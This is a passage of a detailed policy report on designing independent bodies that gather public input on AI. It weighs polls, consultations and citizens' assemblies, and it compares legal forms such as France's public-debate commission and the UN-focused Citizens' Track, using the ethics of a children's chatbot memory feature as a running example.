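# Independent bodies that gather public input on AI: mandate, neutrality, staffing and funding

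## What a body between citizens and decision-makers would do

Public input on artificial intelligence (AI) is what people outside government and industry tell decision-makers about which uses they accept, which risks worry them, and what trade-offs they would make. Governments ask for it through formal consultations, and some AI companies have run experiments of their own. Researchers and campaigners have proposed going further by creating an intermediate body, an organisation that would collect the public's views, combine them and pass them to decision-makers without making any decisions itself.

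The need for an independent body depends on how well the present channels work. A regulator or an AI company can already learn what the public thinks from elections, polls, consultations or a public-input exercise of its own, but each of these has a known flaw.

### Elections and polls

Elections carry the most authority because the public can use them to remove someone from office, but they are a poor source of information about AI. The American midterms of November 2026 are a fair test, since many local ballots included measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local measures, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Yet in post-election polling described by Brent Buchanan, who heads the Republican polling firm Cygnal, AI came last among the things that drove people's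 votes, at 1%. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, said the same anger over data centers helped shape key races. Both accounts may be right. A vote for a candidate combines AI with prices, taxes and every other issue, and nobody can separate them afterwards. A ballot measure does isolate a question, but officials can't learn from a vote against a nearby data center how the public thinks a chatbot should treat children.

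Polls can ask about anything, and good ones reach people who would never write to a ministry. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that used probability samples, in which pollsters pick people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. In all five, more people took a negative view of AI than a positive one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The finding that negative views outnumber positive ones is solid, but the size of the gap depends on the wording, since 37% of Pew's respondents took the middle answer when the question offered one. Panels that anyone can join are much less reliable. In one opt-in poll that Roser cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample,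 3% did.

A newer worry is that AI agents could pose as human participants in online surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent whose survey answers passed for a human's. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a later analysis found little sign of such agents in real survey data so far, though two of the researchers who did the analysis work for Prolific, which supplies survey participants.

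Even with better sampling, most people polled have had no reason to think the question through. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* calls this "rational ignorance". Informing oneself takes time and one person's opinion changes very little, so people answer from headlines. In an October 2026 poll covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of Americans chose "too fast". An official can learn the public mood from that figure but not which remedy people want, because the same answer fits a licensing scheme, a pause or stricter liability. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, accordingly treats polls as broad indicators of how people might judge a proposal.

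### Open consultations

In an open consultation, a government publishes a document or a list of questions and invites anyone to respond. The answers are longer and more specific than those in a poll, and the government has at least promised to read them. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined AI consultations in three countries, choosing ones whose comments the governments had published. They sorted respondents by how they described themselves and asked the same questions about each consultation: how the government reached people, what it gave them to read, who answered, and whether it used the comments.

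| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Discussion paper on safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Written comments | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 are public |
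| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academia, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of public comments |
| Outreach | Speeches in Washington and an official notice | Posts on the ministry's website and social media | Online paper, a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables |
| What followed | A report that mentioned the comments without showing their influence | A final roadmap six days after closing, with the draft's structure and content | An interim response that tied concerns to measures |

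The American figure is about one person in a million. The way the consultations were run explains some of this. The US agency posed 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. Ministry staff told the researchers that they had analysed the comments carefully and worked relevant ones into the final text, but the text highlights no changes. Australia tried harder, and it was also helped by the consultation's overlap with the official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

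Aaronson and Moreno then placed each country on a scale used by public participation practitioners, which runs from informing people, through consulting and involving them, to letting them decide. They added two steps in the middle, acknowledging comments and being responsive to them. They judged that all three governments acknowledged comments but none was responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which explained how the comments had led it to set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards. The verdict is easier to accept for the United States and Colombia, because neither government documented what it had done with the comments. The public appears to expect governments to be unresponsive. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across member countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

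Higher turnout alone would not have helped much, though they also emphasize how low it was. Canada's AI consultation of October 2025 drew more than 11,000 participants, but ISED, the federal industry department, reports in *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* that 35% of them came from IT, technology or cybersecurity. An open call draws only people who hear about it and care enough to answer, however many respond. Some people who cared a great deal chose not to take part. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa describes a group of critics who thought the survey was biased towards particular outcomes, boycotted it and opened a rival People's Consultation on AI.

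Canada's case also shows how much depends on who summarizes the public's input. The department used AI models to sort 64,600 responses and published a summary without saying how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* found words about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Keyword counts are crude, since someone who writes "privacy" may be content, but they give some idea of how divided the responses were, which the official summary did not. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the official summary with the 32 expert papers the government had also commissioned and found that it mostly left out their sharp disagreements over regulation. Geist also used chatbots for the comparison, but the expert papers are public, so anyone can check it.

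A different weakness of AI companies' own exercises is that the company picks the questions and can ignore the answers, as DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* points out. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, drew principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. But a small internal team, with a handful of outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore asks the company to remedy the lack of public input.

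### The chain from citizen to decision

An intermediate body would try to combine the representative sample of a poll with the detail of a consultation, and give participants time to think. Besides the participants, each exercise has a commissioner, an operator and a recipient. The commissioner orders the exercise and sets its question. The operator recruits people, briefs them, facilitates their discussions and writes the report. The recipient is the government, regulator, international forum or AI company that is meant to act on the result. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, an AI company that asks the public about its own product is both commissioner and recipient. An intermediate body would normally be the operator, or hire and supervise one.

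Suppose a company is deciding whether its chatbot should remember what a child tells it. Memory would make the chatbot a better tutor and might let it detect over some weeks that the child is in trouble. It would also create a file on someone too young to agree to one. Engineers can explain what the memory stores, but deciding how much privacy to give up for a better tutor is a matter of values. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) observes that a small group inside a company currently often sets the rules for AI behaviour behind closed doors.

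Suppose a national regulator is drafting a rule and commissions the body to gather public input. The regulator first proposes asking "Should chatbots store children's data?", and most people would probably say no. The body's staff would press for a question that includes the trade-offs: at what ages, for how long, with what access for parents, and what should happen when a child mentions abuse. The regulator would still set the question, but it would have to show it to staff who have a reason to object if it is slanted.

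Next the operator chooses participants by lottery, a method called sortition, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, region and education. Taiwan did this in 2024 to decide how to respond to fraudulent AI-generated advertisements. Tang, the country's first digital minister, recalls that the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask for ideas, then chose 447 people who statistically matched the wider population and seated them at tables of ten. A lottery avoids the main fault of an open call, which is that people can get in because they care unusually strongly about the issue or employ a lobbyist. People can still decline the invitation, and those who do may differ from those who accept. In the chatbot case, the people most affected are minors, so the operator must either extend the lottery to teenagers or hear from children separately.

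What the participants do next depends on the format. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot that hears evidence, discusses it over several days and makes recommendations. Denizen's *Citizens' Assemblies* likens it to jury duty for policy, although an assembly's recommendations, unlike a jury's verdict, are not normally binding. Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on its own use of AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends, spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. An assembly on the chatbot question could propose an answer the regulator had not considered, such as having the chatbot's memory expire at the end of each school year.

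A deliberative poll asks a representative sample the same questions before and after discussion. After the first survey, the operator sends participants balanced briefing materials and brings them together, typically for a weekend, to talk in small moderated groups and question competing experts. Their answers can change considerably. At a British event in 2010, support for making MPs and civil servants disclose all their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%, according to Stanford University. The centre that publishes these results also receives the fees from the method's trademark, which is held by the method's inventor, James Fishkin. A before-and-after difference also cannot by itself separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing. Decision-makers can still learn which opinions people keep after a weekend of discussion, which an ordinary poll cannot show.

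The operator must now combine the individual answers into a collective finding. This step is called aggregation, and the choice of method can change the finding. Say that 58% of participants want chatbot memory switched off for under-13s, with parents strongly in favour and everyone else split. Under majority rule, the finding is that memory should be switched off. Another method is to look for bridging statements, which have support in each of several groups that otherwise disagree. This might yield "a child should be able to see and delete whatever the chatbot has stored". Both findings accurately reflect the same participants' answers. The body has to choose its method before seeing the answers, because otherwise it could pick one that gives the result it wants.

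Finally, the report goes to the recipients, here the regulator and perhaps the companies that make the chatbots. Whether they read it depends largely on whether their procedures include a docking point, a fixed step at which public input must be heard or considered. The regulator might bind itself to answer the report in writing before it issues a final rule, or a company might add the report to the review each product passes before release. In Colombia, six days passed between the last comment and the final roadmap, which suggests that public input may go unread without a docking point.

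The body cannot do this work if one side in the dispute has reason to think the exercise is rigged. It needs independence, meaning freedom from control by its funders, commissioners and recipients. Independence helps with credible neutrality but does not guarantee it. A procedure is credibly neutral when outsiders can see from its design that it favours no person or side. The body is always at risk of capture, which means coming to serve an interested party instead of the public.

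### Regulators, evaluators and campaigns

A regulator makes binding rules and can punish those who break them. An intermediate body may recommend that a government create one. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression proposed a Digital Services Regulator, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, but their role ended with the proposal.

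A technical evaluator finds out what an AI system does. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have to their systems. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, accept that such evaluators could report whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace of development, but object that they would judge against risk thresholds the companies define. How much risk is tolerable is partly a question for the people who would bear it, and evaluators cannot answer it by examining the model. With the chatbot, an evaluator could establish whether the delete button really deletes, but not whether parents should control it.

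Campaign groups start from a position and recruit people who share it. Citizens' Track on AI, for example, campaigns to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. An intermediate body has to publish its findings even if its own staff dislike them, including a finding that people would rather leave the matter to experts.

Some proposals go beyond advice and give citizens part of the decision. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a scheme in which a council would select three constitutions for AI systems from a pool of candidates. The council would include 100 representative citizens serving two-year terms. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues for giving citizens a share of decision-making authority. These may be good ideas, but they need a different justification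 from proposals for advisory bodies, because a body that makes decisions must answer for them.

### The objection that parliaments already do this

The main case against an intermediate body is that democracies already have one in parliament. Its members hear from constituents, summon experts, weigh AI against every other claim on public attention, and can lose their seats if they get it wrong. People picked by lottery don't have to weigh AI against other issues and can't be voted out. Worse, a new body blurs responsibility. If the rule on chatbot memory turns out badly, the minister can blame the citizens who asked for it, and they can reply that they only advised.

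Defenders reply that the body supplies information and leaves the decision to those who already make it. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the public defines values and priorities and experts work out the implementation. On this view, a deliberative poll, like a census, informs parliament rather than competing with it. It also shows legislators what a cross-section of people think once they know more, which letters from constituents do not.

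Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, argues on Denizen's podcast that assembly members don't have to seek re-election or finance a campaign. Elected officials and candidates do face that pressure. Mills reports that Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors, announced about $100 million when it launched in 2025. But voters can't remove assembly members either, so their freedom from elections is a fair reason to seek their advice but not to give them power.

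The reply therefore holds only as long as the body just informs decisions, and its supporters sometimes propose a larger role. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly meeting in advance could help set the limits within which officials may act in an emergency. The more closely officials kept to those limits, the more force the objection would regain. A workable test is whether, after a bad decision, a voter can still name the elected or appointed person who made it. That is easier when the recipient has to give its own reasons for accepting or rejecting each recommendation, and easier still when parliament commissions the body, since the body then works for the institution it supposedly displaces.

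## Setting the body's task and choosing its legal form

The founders of an intermediate body should decide which questions it will take on before they choose its legal form. For example, the body needs a right to see documents if it reviews how officials behaved, but not if it asks people about their values.

### Which questions suit the public

The suggestion that an assembly could limit emergency action in advance is part of a broader 2026 argument that divides AI governance into four tasks: stating what society values and how much risk it will accept, diagnosing technical incidents, choosing how to respond to an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. According to this argument, citizens' assemblies are well suited to stating values and to the later review, but should leave diagnosis to specialists and help with emergencies only in advance.

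Few people would dispute that an assembly is poorly suited to diagnosing faults. If the children's chatbot started showing one child's stored conversations to another, somebody would have to find the fault within hours, but an assembly takes weeks to recruit. Its members would also lack the specialised knowledge, and briefing them fully might show an attacker how to repeat the leak.

Emergencies are harder because officials have to act quickly while staying within limits that the public accepts. Before an emergency, an assembly could decide that a regulator may switch off the memory of every children's chatbot for two weeks without asking anyone, but may not read the stored conversations to trace a leak. But real emergencies often differ from the ones people prepared for, so the assembly would have to state its limits fairly generally, and officials can more easily interpret general limits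 in their own favour.

The claim about values rests partly on France's Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members, chosen by lottery, had to work out how to cut national emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. They made value judgments about which burdens were fair, but the government had already set the target, and they produced 149 policy proposals. The Convention is good evidence that lay people can turn a goal into measures they consider fair, but much weaker evidence that they can choose the goal.

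Values are also difficult to separate from facts when the subject is AI. How much risk people should accept from a new model depends on how likely the harm is, and experts disagree about that. Asking an assembly for its values in general would not solve this problem, and it would leave out the trade-offs, as the regulator's first question about children's data did.

The use of assemblies for review has been tested less. Judging whether officials kept within agreed limits resembles a jury's work, and there is usually time to do it properly. But a jury relies on a court's power to compel evidence, while an assembly reviewing the chatbot leak would depend on the company and the regulator for its facts. The secrecy that kept it out of the diagnosis would therefore hinder its review too. Members would also know the outcome, and might condemn a reasonable decision because it turned out badly.

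The nearest AI precedent is the People's Panel on AI, which Davies cites as an example in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. During the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, members of the public with no particular experience of AI governance spent four days following webcasts and fringe events and questioning experts who had taken part, then wrote recommendations. The Panel suggests that ordinary people can follow an expert event and respond to it sensibly, but nobody asked them to judge whether an institution had exceeded its powers. A body that wants to take on review should therefore secure access to records, then have a technical evaluator establish what happened before the citizens meet.

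The four tasks don't address whether the decision is still open, which matters at least as much. If a company has already built the memory feature and signed contracts with schools, asking the public whether it should exist wastes their time. Before accepting a question, the body should ask the recipient in writing what it could still change and by what date.

### Who puts questions on the agenda

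A commissioner can influence the result by choosing what to ask, and governments, companies and philanthropic funders each have questions they would rather avoid.

Governments tend to seek public input when they want help with a decision or support for one. This can work well. In 2025 the UK's Department for Education commissioned a dialogue on generative AI in schools, for which teachers ran classroom discussions from a toolkit. According to Davies, more than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, and many of the views they gave were critical. They stressed the relationship between students and teachers, and the government changed its standards for generative AI in schools. Davies works for Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that lists the dialogue among its own projects, so this account of its effect isn't disinterested. Still, the dialogue had a chance of changing policy because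 the department that commissioned it was also responsible for the policy. But a ministry committed to bringing AI into classrooms has little reason to ask whether AI should be there at all.

Companies have the same difficulty to a greater degree. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes exercises that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A product team can act on answers about how a product should behave, but a company is much less likely to ask whether it should release the product at all, or how fast it should build the next one. Participants may answer the narrow question in good faith, and the company may later present their work as public consent to everything it does.

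Philanthropic funders have priorities, even though they have no product to defend. In *Why we're winding up in 2027* (2026), Connected by Data's founder, Jeni Tennison, writes that the need for money can lead nonprofits to take projects skewed towards what funders think is right, and that nonprofits tend to crowd into whatever areas have funding, without coordinating. This would affect an intermediate body gradually. For example, if no foundation had a programme on care homes, a question about AI in care homes might never come up, even though nobody had forbidden it.

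The best protection is probably to let several parties propose questions. French law gives that right to parliamentary minorities and to residents, as described below, and in East Belgium a permanent council of citizens chosen by lottery picks the topics. A new AI body could reserve some of its exercises each year for questions from petitions. It should also publish the questions it turns down, with reasons, which would cost almost nothing and let outsiders notice if the rejected questions were always the awkward ones.

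### Five designs

Connected by Data published a paper on options for a global citizens' assembly on AI in September 2024 and considers it one of the foundations of its current work (Connected by Data, 2026). The paper sets out five designs for a global assembly, but someone setting up a national body faces much the same choice.

The most modest design is a citizens' review of an expert event or report, as with the People's Panel. A summit sets the date and subject and provides experts to question, which keeps the exercise small and gives it an obvious audience. But this means the experts choose the subject, and the delegates may have left by the time the citizens respond.

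An independent global assembly would have its own agenda and give its members enough time to learn. Davies describes a recent model in climate policy, the Global Citizens' Assembly, which chose 100 people by sortition for an assembly linked to COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil. They spent more than 40 hours learning before they made recommendations. An assembly like that is easy to explain and to report on. But it has only one member for about every 80 million people in the world, and because it doesn't belong to any particular institution, there may be none that has to respond to its recommendations.

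Distributed dialogues consist of many local meetings, which groups run in their own languages using shared materials. The classroom discussions in England worked this way. These dialogues reach people who would never join a formal assembly, and they create local groups who know something about AI. But the quality of the meetings varies, and the organisers may struggle to draw overall conclusions from hundreds of different conversations.

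In a fourth design, people submit statements and vote on them through an online platform, and software analyses the votes for patterns. Many people can take part quickly and at low cost per person, although they typically learn less than they would from meeting experts in person. This design also leaves out people who are offline. Research presented at the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), an annual meeting of people who work on public involvement in AI, showed the limits of relying on digital participation alone, and Davies concludes that organisers need community groups to reach the people it misses.

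Under the remaining design, the body commissions others to run deliberations, for instance by paying an assembly that already meets on climate or health to spend a day on AI. This suits a new organisation because it can start with a handful of staff and rely on the trust that local operators have earned. A Kenyan operator will know better than staff in Geneva how to recruit in rural Kenya. The design also separates the people who write the question from those who run the sessions, so each group can object to the other's mistakes. If the body hires two operators to put the same question to similar groups and the answers differ widely, it has reason to trust either result less.

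The commissioning design has its own weaknesses. AI becomes one item on an agenda that another organisation sets, and may get an afternoon when it needs a weekend. Operators that rely on one buyer may give that buyer what it seems to want. Relatively few organisations run deliberations for a living, so some are likely to end up advising the body that hires them. The body would need to keep anyone who sells deliberation off its board, or at least out of its contract decisions. It would also need a core set of questions that every operator asks in the same words, and a common format for results. Connected by Data is considering a multilingual data standard for describing participation processes and what they produce, which would help with the format.

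### Sciencewise, a commissioning body in practice

Since 2004, Britain has run something close to the commissioning design through Sciencewise, a government-funded programme that helps public bodies hold dialogues on science and technology. It began after disputes over mad cow disease and genetically modified crops had damaged trust in official science. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency, later took it over.

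When a department or regulator brings Sciencewise a policy question, Sciencewise shares the cost and provides specialists who help turn the question into something the public can discuss. A contractor then recruits the participants and runs the meetings, an oversight group of people with different interests in the subject checks the materials, and a separate evaluator assesses the dialogue. In 2012, the UK's fertility regulator used Sciencewise support for a dialogue on mitochondrial replacement, a technique that uses a donor's egg to avoid passing on certain inherited diseases. Participants broadly supported the technique, and in 2015 parliament approved regulations permitting it. The dialogue was one part of a long process that also included several scientific reviews, so its effect on the outcome is uncertain.

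The public body that receives a Sciencewise report has asked for the dialogue and paid part of the bill, so it already has a reason to read the report. But this also means that Sciencewise mostly takes up questions that a public body is willing to ask. A citizen who thinks the government is ignoring something cannot use the programme to force a discussion. No statute protects the programme, so the agency that runs it could close it through an ordinary budget decision.

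### Comparing legal forms

A body can be formally independent but have very little independence in practice. A better guide to its position is who can abolish it, who appoints its head, and who has to listen to it. The answers below describe typical arrangements, most of which founders can improve by contract or in the founding documents.

| Legal form | Who can abolish it | Who appoints its head | Who must listen |
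|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory authority | Parliament, by repealing the law | Usually the head of state or a minister, sometimes with a parliamentary check | Whoever the law names |
| Office attached to a parliament | Parliament, by law or by ending its budget | A parliamentary board or committee | The committee that asked, mostly by custom |
| Programme in a public agency | The agency or its ministry | The agency's management | The public body that commissioned the exercise, by agreement |
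| Charity | Its trustees, or in practice its funders | Its trustees | Nobody, unless a recipient agrees to |
| University centre | The university | The university | Nobody, unless a recipient agrees to |
| Body linked to the UN | The UN organ that created it | The Secretary-General or a UN organ | Member states may take note of its findings |

An office attached to a parliament depends on the goodwill of the elected members, although it seems like the natural answer to the objection that parliaments already represent the public. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by refusing to fund it, but never repealed the law that created it. The Danish Board of Technology, well known for its panels of lay citizens, lost its status as a state body in 2012 and continued as a private foundation. Both had reputations for careful work when this happened.

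A university or charity is far quicker to set up. In 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day stakeholder assembly with 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civil society and the wider public. One of its recommendations to the UK government was a permanent and properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI and society, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The university could evidently get officials to attend, but it could not oblige the government to respond. Most participants also seem to have been there because of their work, so the recommendation is stronger evidence of interest among people in and around institutions than of public demand.

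Founders of a charity can also decide how long it will operate. When Connected by Data began in 2022, it set itself a maximum of five years, for reasons that also apply to intermediate bodies. A small organisation can concentrate on one problem and then reconsider, rather than changing direction with each change in the technology. It has less reason to compete for credit. Its staff know when their jobs will end, which Tennison thinks is much easier to live with than months of not knowing. But she concedes that trust and networks take time to build, and that some funders turned the organisation down because it would not be around afterwards. A fixed term seems sensible for a single campaign, but it is a poor fit for a body whose value lies in people having seen it behave fairly over many years.

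### France's commission for public debate

A body created by statute takes the longest to set up but has the most protection, and France has the best example. Parliament created the National Commission for Public Debate (Commission nationale du débat public, CNDP) in a 1995 law named after Michel Barnier, then the environment minister, following years of protest over large projects such as the high-speed railway to the Mediterranean. A 2002 law made the commission an independent administrative authority, which is part of the state but takes no orders from ministers. Its members include elected politicians, judges and representatives of environmental groups, trade unions and employers. The President of the Republic appoints the head, but the responsible committees in the two houses of parliament can together block a nomination by a three-fifths vote.

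The CNDP controls a step in the procedure but cannot stop a project. Developers of the largest projects must notify it, and it decides whether to hold a full public debate or a lighter consultation under a guarantor it appoints. A debate usually lasts up to four months and is open to anyone. The commission publishes an account of the arguments without giving an opinion on the project. The developer then has three months to announce whether it will go ahead and what it will change. This duty to respond is the most useful part of the French system for the designer of an AI body, because the law obliges the recipient to answer while leaving it to make the decision and take the blame for it.

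Besides ministers, sixty members of either house of parliament or 500,000 residents can ask for a national debate on a planned policy reform, but only if the reform would significantly affect the environment or regional planning. The commission could therefore consider a very large data center as a project, but another body would have to handle a rule about what chatbots remember.

The commission has once tried to debate an emerging technology in general, when several ministries asked it to hold a national debate on nanotechnology. The debate ran from October 2009 to February 2010. Protesters repeatedly disrupted meetings, arguing that the state had already committed itself to the technology and that the debate was meant to make people accept it. The commission cancelled some of the public meetings and moved others online. Its legal independence did not answer the complaint, because the protesters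 objected to the ministries' decision to invest, not to how the meetings were run. An AI body could easily meet the same reaction if its first task came from a government that had just announced large subsidies for AI.

While the commission was holding a debate on new nuclear reactors in the winter of 2022–23, the Senate voted to speed up their construction and to remove a limit on nuclear energy's share of electricity. The law required the developer, but not parliament, to wait for the end of the debate and respond to it.

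Governments have also tried to reduce what the commission covers. In 2021 a decree raised the cost thresholds above which developers have to notify it, so fewer projects qualified. In late 2024 Michel Barnier's government proposed removing industrial projects from its remit altogether, arguing that this would speed up reindustrialisation. The case for speed is reasonable, since a debate adds months to projects that may already have taken years to plan. But the commission's design has a weakness, because although a statute establishes the commission, the thresholds that determine its workload are set by decrees that ministers can change without a vote in parliament. The founders of an AI body with statutory powers should put the triggers for its involvement in the law itself.

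### The Citizens' Track on AI Governance

No statute could create an international equivalent of the French commission. The main current attempt to build one by other means is the Citizens' Track on AI Governance, which grew out of discussions at PAIRS in early 2026. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes a kick-off meeting in March where participants planned a position paper, a collection of cases and a presence in Geneva, where the UN was to hold its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All three were ready by July.

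The white paper, *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, came out on 6 July 2026, the day the Dialogue opened. Its four authors work at Connected by Data, the University of Sheffield, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Iswe Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) summarises the proposal as three connected parts. International forums would engage the public from the top down, community assemblies would work from the bottom up, and purpose-built docking points would link the two.

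According to the summary of the paper on the Citizens' Track on AI, leaders of international AI governance should commit to creating docking points, funders should pay for local assemblies and the institutions that connect them to global forums, and people who run deliberations should share evidence and materials. The local events need not all be formal citizens' assemblies. In Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies distinguishes short community conversations, longer and more structured community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies. The three formats differ in how much recruitment, preparation and facilitation they need.

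The case book that accompanies the white paper covers more than 80 public exercises on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield. This participation shows that the public can discuss AI and wants to. The figures don't measure how often the exercises changed a decision, and failures are probably underrepresented because the organisers invited people to nominate examples.

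#### What it asked of the UN

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue in August 2025 as an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Davies submitted the Track's requests during the preparations. The draft agenda was already public, so Davies separated the requests that the first meeting could still act on from those for later meetings.

The requests for July 2026 were small. They included exhibition space for the results of earlier public dialogues, places on the speaking list for people who had represented them, and live video links so that citizens meeting elsewhere could question experts at the Dialogue. Davies's proposals for later years went further. An international civic assembly would contribute to the agenda beforehand and have slots on the main programme, and a standing mechanism would track how public input had shaped the discussions and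 report back to the people who gave it. The UN would not have to organise the local dialogues. In Davies's view, it would encourage them just by showing that it would listen.

The Dialogue is an odd recipient, though. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum and that each meeting ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. A docking point there would let citizens be heard at a meeting that makes no decisions, in the hope that governments use what they hear when making decisions elsewhere. That may be worthwhile because the summary is one of the few documents on AI that draws on a meeting open to every government. But it would give citizens much less than the French developer's duty to reply does.

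The Track also wants ways to feed into the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, the next in a series that began with the UK's in 2023. A single host government has more freedom over its programme than UN co-chairs do, so the summit is the easier route. The Swiss foreign ministry is among the Track's seed funders, so the Track has at least some official sympathy.

#### How governments received it

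More than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in July. The Track launched its white paper at one of 59 official side events and showed the case book at an exhibition that followed. On 8 July it held a working session during a day of meetings at the UN's Geneva headquarters. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) counts 180 attendees for the whole day, including 19 from governments and 17 from industry. The people who would have to grant docking points were therefore a small minority of the day's attendees, and some of them may not have attended the Track's session.

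The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then published their summary. According to the United Nations, it identified four areas of emerging convergence: AI has great promise and wide-ranging implications; countries remain divided in their capacity to develop and govern it; human rights, and especially children, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions public deliberation or a citizens' track. The last comes closest. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives its fuller wording, which calls for stronger "multistakeholder engagement" to advance inclusive approaches. In UN usage that generally means engaging organisations such as companies, universities and campaign groups, rather than a cross-section of the public.

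Davies had asked the UN to treat capacity-building as more than access to technology, so that citizens can make active choices about whether and how to use AI. The co-chairs also say that capacity matters, not just access. But CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes capacity mainly as computing power, data, skills and institutions in developing countries, which is a different concern from Davies's.

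It would be unfair to call this a rejection, because the Track's larger requests were for future meetings and the summary records the co-chairs' own observations, which no government negotiated. The Track's submission was also one of 1,532 that the co-chairs worked with. A more telling problem is the unclear link between input and outcomes. The United Nations says that the submissions helped to inform the agenda, but it defines inclusion as a real chance to contribute and "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". The Global Network Initiative reports that participants at the 8 July meetings complained that it remained unclear how input shapes outcomes. The tracking mechanism that Davies proposed would address this problem, and the UN could adopt it without convening an assembly.

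#### Who runs it

The Citizens' Track on AI has no legal form of its own yet. Connected by Data acts as its interim secretariat, and a new host may take over subscribers' details, according to the sign-up form on the Track's website. At the end of July 2026, Connected by Data was planning a delivery unit that would work like a start-up. It was also looking into governance and into fiscal hosting, in which an established organisation holds a project's money and signs its contracts. The next steps had no dedicated budget.

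Connected by Data's five years run out in about the spring of 2027. The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Geneva summit is in the same year, so the secretariat could disappear just when the Track needs it most. Connected by Data could instead continue in another form, perhaps as an administrative home for shared projects such as PAIRS. Macaulay (2026) wrote in *Weeknotes* in late August that in September the board would discuss a proposal on the organisation's future.

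The Citizens' Track on AI scheduled workshops for mid-September, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. It hopes that hundreds of assemblies will feed into the next Dialogue, which leaves less than eight months between designing the toolkit and delivering the results. On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed new co-chairs for 2027, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. Because the co-chairs change every year, any informal understanding with the previous pair has lapsed, and the Track has to win over the new ones.

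Whoever takes over as host will also have to decide whether the Track is a campaign or an intermediate body, since it is currently trying to be both. Its white paper refers to accountability through "hard civic power", and participants in the July session described public participation as a corrective to the concentration of power in a few countries and leading AI companies. An AI company, or a government that hosts one, could reasonably doubt that an organisation with that aim would report neutrally if the assemblies turned out to be unconcerned about AI. The Track's 31 listed supporters also include organisations that run deliberations professionally and could expect work if it succeeds. One solution would be for the coalition to keep campaigning for docking points while a separate body collects and reports public views, with its own board that includes none of the campaign's supporters.

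## Making neutrality visible to people who distrust each other

A separate board would keep campaigners away from the findings, but an AI company or a rival government would still want to check that nobody had biased the exercise. Such outsiders can't attend every meeting and have no reason to take the organisers' word, so the body has to work in a way that lets them find any bias.

### Buterin's four rules

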